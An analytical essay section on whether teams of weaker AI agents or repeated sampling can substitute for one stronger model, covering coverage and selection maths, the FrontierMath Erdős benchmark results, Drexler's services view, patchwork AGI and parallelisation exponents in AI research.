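*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after the engineer who had people pull on ropes, describes a way to estimate the useful size of a team from a small trial. The method uses the variety of the agents' answers, and how often the agents are right or wrong together, to estimate two numbers, *c* and β, which describe how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. If β is about zero, that number has a fixed ceiling, like the one that correlated errors place on a vote. If β is above zero, additional agents keep adding some independent evidence. The method could save developers from testing every possible team size, but it measures the independence of complete answers, not whether a task has been divided well.

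The most recent evidence, from October 2026, suggests that the best team size also depends on what the agents do. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests of programming teams in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led 2, 4, 8 or 16 workers that used a cheaper model, Luna. When the workers helped with planning, teams with two workers did 3.2 per cent better than a solo agent, and teams with sixteen did 7.1 per cent better. When the workers wrote or checked code, four did better than two, but adding more, up to sixteen, gave no further improvement. Extra workers may help more with planning because the leader can take ideas from several plans, while a second version of the same code is mostly wasted.

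With sixteen planners, the mixed team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70 per cent less. Its advantage over a solo agent is harder to interpret, because each worker adds computation as well as another plan. Separating these effects would require giving a solo Sol agent the same budget as the mixed team, perhaps to draft several plans in fresh contexts before writing any code.

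## Whether many weaker AI systems can replace one stronger system

In one sense, enough weak workers can always replace a stronger system, because they can do its calculations by hand. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine with a fixed set of simple rules can imitate any other machine of its kind, given a description of that machine and enough time and memory. Clerks with paper could follow the same rules. A language model computes its output with a very long series of multiplications and additions, so the clerks could reproduce the strongest model's answers without understanding the questions.

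This simulation argument shows that weaker systems can in principle solve any problem a stronger system can, but not what resources or how much time they would need. Suppose a strong model needs a trillion arithmetic operations for each token, and a clerk takes ten seconds over each operation. Eight billion clerks who divided the work perfectly would finish a token in about 21 minutes. They could not begin the next token until they had finished the previous one, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take them two weeks. A million clerks would need about 320 years for the same answer.

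Weak AI systems would be faster than clerks but would waste an enormous amount of computation. If a small model uses ten billion operations per token and writes twenty tokens to multiply two numbers, it uses 200 billion operations for one multiplication. Running the strong model directly on the same hardware would take about 200 billion times fewer operations.

The argument also assumes that someone supplies the program. The clerks need the strong model's parameters, the numbers its developers found through training, and an office that has them is already running the strong system on very slow hardware. If training took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, eight billion clerks would need about four billion years to find the numbers themselves. Weaker AI systems could instead use ordinary computers to train a stronger successor. *Superintelligence 5* explains that Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence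 differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others. However, weaker systems that trained a successor would have built a stronger system rather than replaced one.

Bostrom's conjecture survives only as a claim about time and computation. Some problems that a stronger system can solve may be out of reach for any group of weaker systems with comparable resources, unless the group first builds a stronger system or gets the method from outside. Whether this is true depends on the problem, and the answer can change if the weaker systems come to need less computation.

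### General capability from many parts

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes an early case that AI could become generally capable without any single general agent. Drexler describes AI systems as services, such as translation or image recognition. Complex services can combine more specialised ones, and some services only coordinate others. Developing new services is itself a service, so a collection that lacks a skill can acquire it. Drexler therefore sees little to gain from building one agent that improves itself and does everything.

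Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks step by step, including the tasks that make up AI research. But if a research task needs an insight that no existing service can provide, the process stops until a person or a better service provides it. He expected the most basic innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

Drexler also allows the individual services to be strong. Translation is a narrow task, but he suggests that the best translation service would have superintelligent knowledge of the world, including history, chemistry and psychology. A collection of such services would be general because it covered many tasks, while each service might be better than any human at its own task. His argument therefore supports replacing one general system with many specialised ones, which may be at least as strong within their specialities. Since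 he wrote, developers have mostly trained large general models and used the same model for many services.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can do any task humans can routinely do, and proposes that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of this standard. In the paper's example, one agent gathers market news and company filings, a second extracts figures from the filings, and a third runs code to find trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and writes a financial report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

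Tomašev and colleagues argue that economics favours patchworks of agents. The strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. Standard protocols let agents find one another and pass work along. Unlike people, agents can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and one coordinator can deal with every agent directly instead of through layers of managers. Tomašev and colleagues think a better coordinator could even suddenly join agents into a patchwork, without anyone noticing at first.

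Kim and colleagues' centralised teams did much better than single agents on work like the financial report, but each part of that report was within some agent's ability. Suppose two agents can each do 60 out of 100 kinds of task, and 30 of these are the same. Together they can do 90, plus any larger tasks they can build from those 90. If one of the remaining ten needs a skill that neither has, sending it back and forth between them won't help. A patchwork of weaker systems can be broad enough to count as AGI and still be unable to do the hardest things that one stronger system can do.

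Some of the advantages that Tomašev and colleagues list also partly conflict with each other. They note that agents may be copies of a single model, which makes conflicting goals less likely. But copies differ only in their tools and instructions, so they have fewer complementary skills than different models do, and they tend to make the same mistakes. The paper supports its hypothesis with arguments and examples but does not test it on a large group of agents. It also argues that no individual system was close to AGI, partly because single agents could complete only short tasks. Single agents have since completed much longer tasks, which weakens this argument.

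### Insights that need one mind

Bostrom's doubts about loosely organised collectives and Wentworth's doubts about dividing problems in general suggest that some insights require one mind to grasp the whole problem. For example, if a combination lock is set to the digits of pi, nobody who works on only one dial will notice the pattern.

A collective of agents can get around this by trying combinations of facts, as long as there are few enough combinations. If a discovery depends on seeing how two out of 10,000 known results fit together, there are about 50 million pairs, and a large collective could examine them all. If it depends on three results, there are 167 billion combinations, and if it depends on five, there are 8 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A person who understands the subject will consider only a few of these. Each agent must also hold all five results in its context and recognise that they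 fit together, and a weak agent might examine the right combination without recognising it.

The brain, like the office of clerks, shows that parts without understanding can produce an insight if they are organised in the right way. None of a person's roughly 86 billion neurons understands anything, which seems to contradict the claim that an insight needs a part that grasps the whole. But this example doesn't show how to organise a group of agents. Evolution and years of learning have shaped the hundreds of trillions of connections between a person's neurons. Agents who send one another notes have far fewer connections, and somebody has to find a good way to arrange them.

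A problem may also need a single mind only briefly, as when someone has to find the colour argument in the domino puzzle. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that coming up with the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. If his experience is typical, one very able mathematician could supply enough lemmas to occupy a large group of weaker provers, but those provers could not have replaced that mathematician.

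### What more attempts can achieve

Weaker systems can also attempt the whole problem again and again. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. The table shows how it grows for problems that all have the same *q*.

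| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

We can't tell from an average success rate which row applies. A model that solves 20 per cent of a test might have a 20 per cent chance on every problem, in which case ten attempts at each would give 89 per cent coverage. Or it might always solve the same fifth of the problems and never the others, in which case more attempts would add nothing.

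Real sets of problems usually lie in between, so returns diminish quickly. If *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after *n* attempts is 1/(*n* + 1), so it takes 99 attempts to reach 1 per cent. If every problem had a *q* of one half, seven attempts would be enough, even though the average success rate of a single attempt would be the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites research in which coverage grew roughly as a power law in the number of attempts on mathematics, programming and formal proofs. Under such a law, steady progress requires multiplying the number of attempts each time, rather than adding a fixed number.

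The system that does best on a single attempt may not solve the most problems over many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that when models are trained with rewards for verified answers, success on a single attempt can rise while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts falls.

### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody knows which attempt was right. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured coverage and selection separately. They had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, attempt each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified eight times. They then used other calls to a language model to reject suspicious repairs and compare the rest in pairs. These calls had no access to the hidden tests that decided the score.

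A single attempt solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks. At least one of the eight attempts was correct on 79.0 per cent, and the selection procedure ended with a correct repair on 76.4 per cent, which is 78 per cent of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored the same 76.4 per cent at a reported $1.05 per task. With three votes on each pair, the weaker model's system scored 76.2 per cent for $1.10. Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the prices and computing budgets were set up differently. It still suggests that repeated attempts can roughly replace a stronger model on some work.

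Sixteen attempts raised coverage only to 79.2 per cent. Some of the remaining tasks may be what Sunkaraneni and colleagues call blind spots, tasks the small model can never solve. Others may have a small positive *q*, and in some cases a faulty hidden test may have rejected a correct repair. Of the tasks the whole system failed with eight attempts, 89 per cent had no correct repair among the eight, so better selection would have helped with only the other 11 per cent.

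Selection was a much greater problem in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026). On a hard set of 441 problems, going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60 to 69 per cent, but the accuracy of the answers the system selected stayed at 38 per cent. Using a larger model to generate answers raised coverage by another 2.8 points but selected accuracy by only 0.6 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

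*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting doesn't select the correct answer when correct answers are rare, because it returns the most common one. Combining many judgments can help even if each is only slightly better than chance. If a judge picks the better of two repairs 54 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 independent judgments is right 79 per cent of the time. But repeated judgments by one model are seldom independent.

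Better information can improve a judge's decisions even when the attempts stay the same. Sunkaraneni and colleagues took a fixed set of repairs by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and let the judge look at the rest of the program. Its accuracy on pairs of repairs rose from 54 to 59 per cent, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent.

The rarer correct answers are, the more reliable a check has to be. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and a test accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Only 9 per cent of the answers that pass are then correct. If the test instead accepts one wrong answer in a million, 99.9 per cent of the answers that pass are correct. Large numbers of weak attempts are therefore most useful in fields such as formal mathematics, where software can check a complete proof almost perfectly.

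### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark comes from such a field. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about them, chose the 68 conjectures he considered hardest and most interesting. Models had to prove or disprove them in Lean. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The software also let models delegate work to subagents, so each model could already work as a small team.

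A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74, about infinite networks, for $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Two successes are too few to measure a success rate well. The 95 per cent interval for Astra runs from about 0.4 to 10 per cent, and for a model with no successes it runs from zero to about 5 per cent. If all five models had been equally good, there would have been a 1 in 25 chance of both successes going to Astra. The score alone is only moderate evidence that the models differed in ability.

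Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the benchmark, got stronger evidence by having Astra repeat the work. Including the first run, Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, and each success cost at most $271. If each of the other four models had even a 50 per cent chance of solving problem 74, all four would fail only one time in 16.

We still can't tell from the run whether enough attempts by a weaker model would replace Astra. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving problem 74 would fail a single attempt 19 times out of 20. It would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, which would cost up to $17,700, while Astra once solved the problem for $47. A model with no chance would also have failed in the benchmark, so only many more attempts could distinguish the two.

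More attempts did help Astra itself. With larger budgets and some changes to the software, it solved three more problems, two of them in only one of three attempts. But the total cost rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts, or about three each. Astra may still be able to solve some of them, since a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved per attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts 73 per cent of the time.

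By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks them. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Other methods or systems could therefore solve at least some of the problems that Astra did not, but without a comparison at equal budgets, we can't tell how much of their success came from greater capability and how much from additional computation.

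A model may also fail a benchmark problem because it has trouble formalising the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A weaker model might have found the right argument for one of the 68 problems and run out of money while formalising it. A team would be more likely to help in that case, because once an argument exists, many workers can formalise its lemmas at the same time.

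### How much a larger research staff adds

Most research is not a series of independent attempts at one question. Models of research often describe the output of *L* people working at the same time as proportional to

$$L^{\lambda}$$

where λ is the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. Below 1, they increasingly duplicate one another's work, wait for results or spend time communicating. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much.

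| λ | Output with 100 times the staff | Output with a million times the staff | Staff needed for ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 63 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 16,000 times | 27 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | 10 times |

These values are mostly guesses. The claim that a software team's output grows with the square root of its size, or λ = 0.5, is based on a handful of projects. People discussing AI research also cite a value of about 0.4, supposedly from studies of software engineering. The exponent may also change as a group grows.

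History is a poor guide to λ because problems change while the number of researchers grows. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, as the number of scientists grew by about as much. Taken literally, this would make λ zero. He blamed the way science is organised, since nobody can read more than a small part of what is published. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist said that many laboratories could do the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but that publishable experiments a few years later required very difficult assemblies of several layers. This increasing difficulty would keep output flat over time even if twice as many scientists could produce twice as much in any given year.

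Working faster avoids much of this penalty, because one person who works ten times as fast doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power for experiments.

| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | nobody above today's median |
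| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | as at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | all among the best in the world |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and think fifty times as fast, so they do fifty years of work in one year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that anyone who agrees should also expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His own best guess is twenty times as fast.

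He made the increase in staff larger than the decrease to allow for worse returns in a bigger company. Five times the staff with an exponent of 0.7 gives a factor of 3.1, and fifty times the staff with an exponent of 0.3 gives 3.2. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed these exponents rather than measuring them. With these exponents, the extra 196,000 researchers would account for only a factor of about three, and most of the speed-up would have to come from faster and better researchers.

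The symmetry between the companies is doubtful for three reasons. A week may be too short to start a project, while a year is long enough. SlowCorp loses its best people, who may matter more than the average employee, whereas AutomatedCorp mostly improves the average employee. Current research methods also suit the current balance between staff and computing power, so having far fewer people could hurt a company more than having far more would help it.

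Greenblatt replies that researchers have kept making progress while the available computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in twelve years, so today's balance between researchers and computing power is unlikely to be special. He also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans. Our ordinary companies would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could use the same arguments to predict that such companies would hardly be faster than their own. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that returns to faster research end at the human level, but it can't show how large those returns are.

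Computing power may limit what a large research staff can achieve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles to very fast progress. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of AI may take months. Training is a serial step of the kind described in Amdahl's law, so additional researchers can shorten it only by finding a faster way to train.

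The formula also does not cover work that no member of the staff can do. It assumes that everyone contributes something, but GPT-4o did not, since its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing even with an expert division of the work.

### Spending the same money on fewer, stronger copies

So far, many weak systems have faced one strong one, but developers can copy the strong system too. Suppose a copy of it costs *c* times as much as a copy of the weak system and does *a* times as much work. The money for *N* weak copies then pays for *N*/*c* strong ones, which produce more in total if

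$$a\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\lambda}>N^{\lambda},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad a>c^{\lambda}$$

If the strong system costs a hundred times as much and λ is 1, each copy of it must do more than a hundred times as much work to justify its price. The threshold falls to ten times if λ is 0.5 and about four times if λ is 0.3. Fewer, stronger researchers therefore become a better choice as it gets harder for them to work in parallel. Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument for cheap agents is most convincing for separate tasks, such as answering thousands of unrelated customers, where λ is close to 1.

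Whether repeated attempts by a weak system can replace a stronger one also depends partly on how hard the problem is. Suppose a weak attempt costs $1 and a strong one $20, attempts are independent, and a reliable check is free. On a hard problem where the weak system succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the strong one 30 per cent, spending $100 gives a 63 per cent chance of success with weak attempts and 83 per cent with strong ones. On an easier problem where they succeed 50 and 95 per cent of the time, five weak attempts costing $5 in total give a 97 per cent chance, slightly better than one strong attempt for $20.

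A large project usually contains both kinds of problem. If it has 1,000 separate subtasks and the weak system can do all but ten, the weak system can never finish the project alone. The strong system could, for $20,000. With a reliable local check, the weak system could try every subtask once for $1,000 and pass its ten failures to the strong system for another $200, assuming each system succeeds on its first attempt at any subtask it can do. Without a check, nobody would know which ten to pass on, and the strong system might have to review all 1,000.
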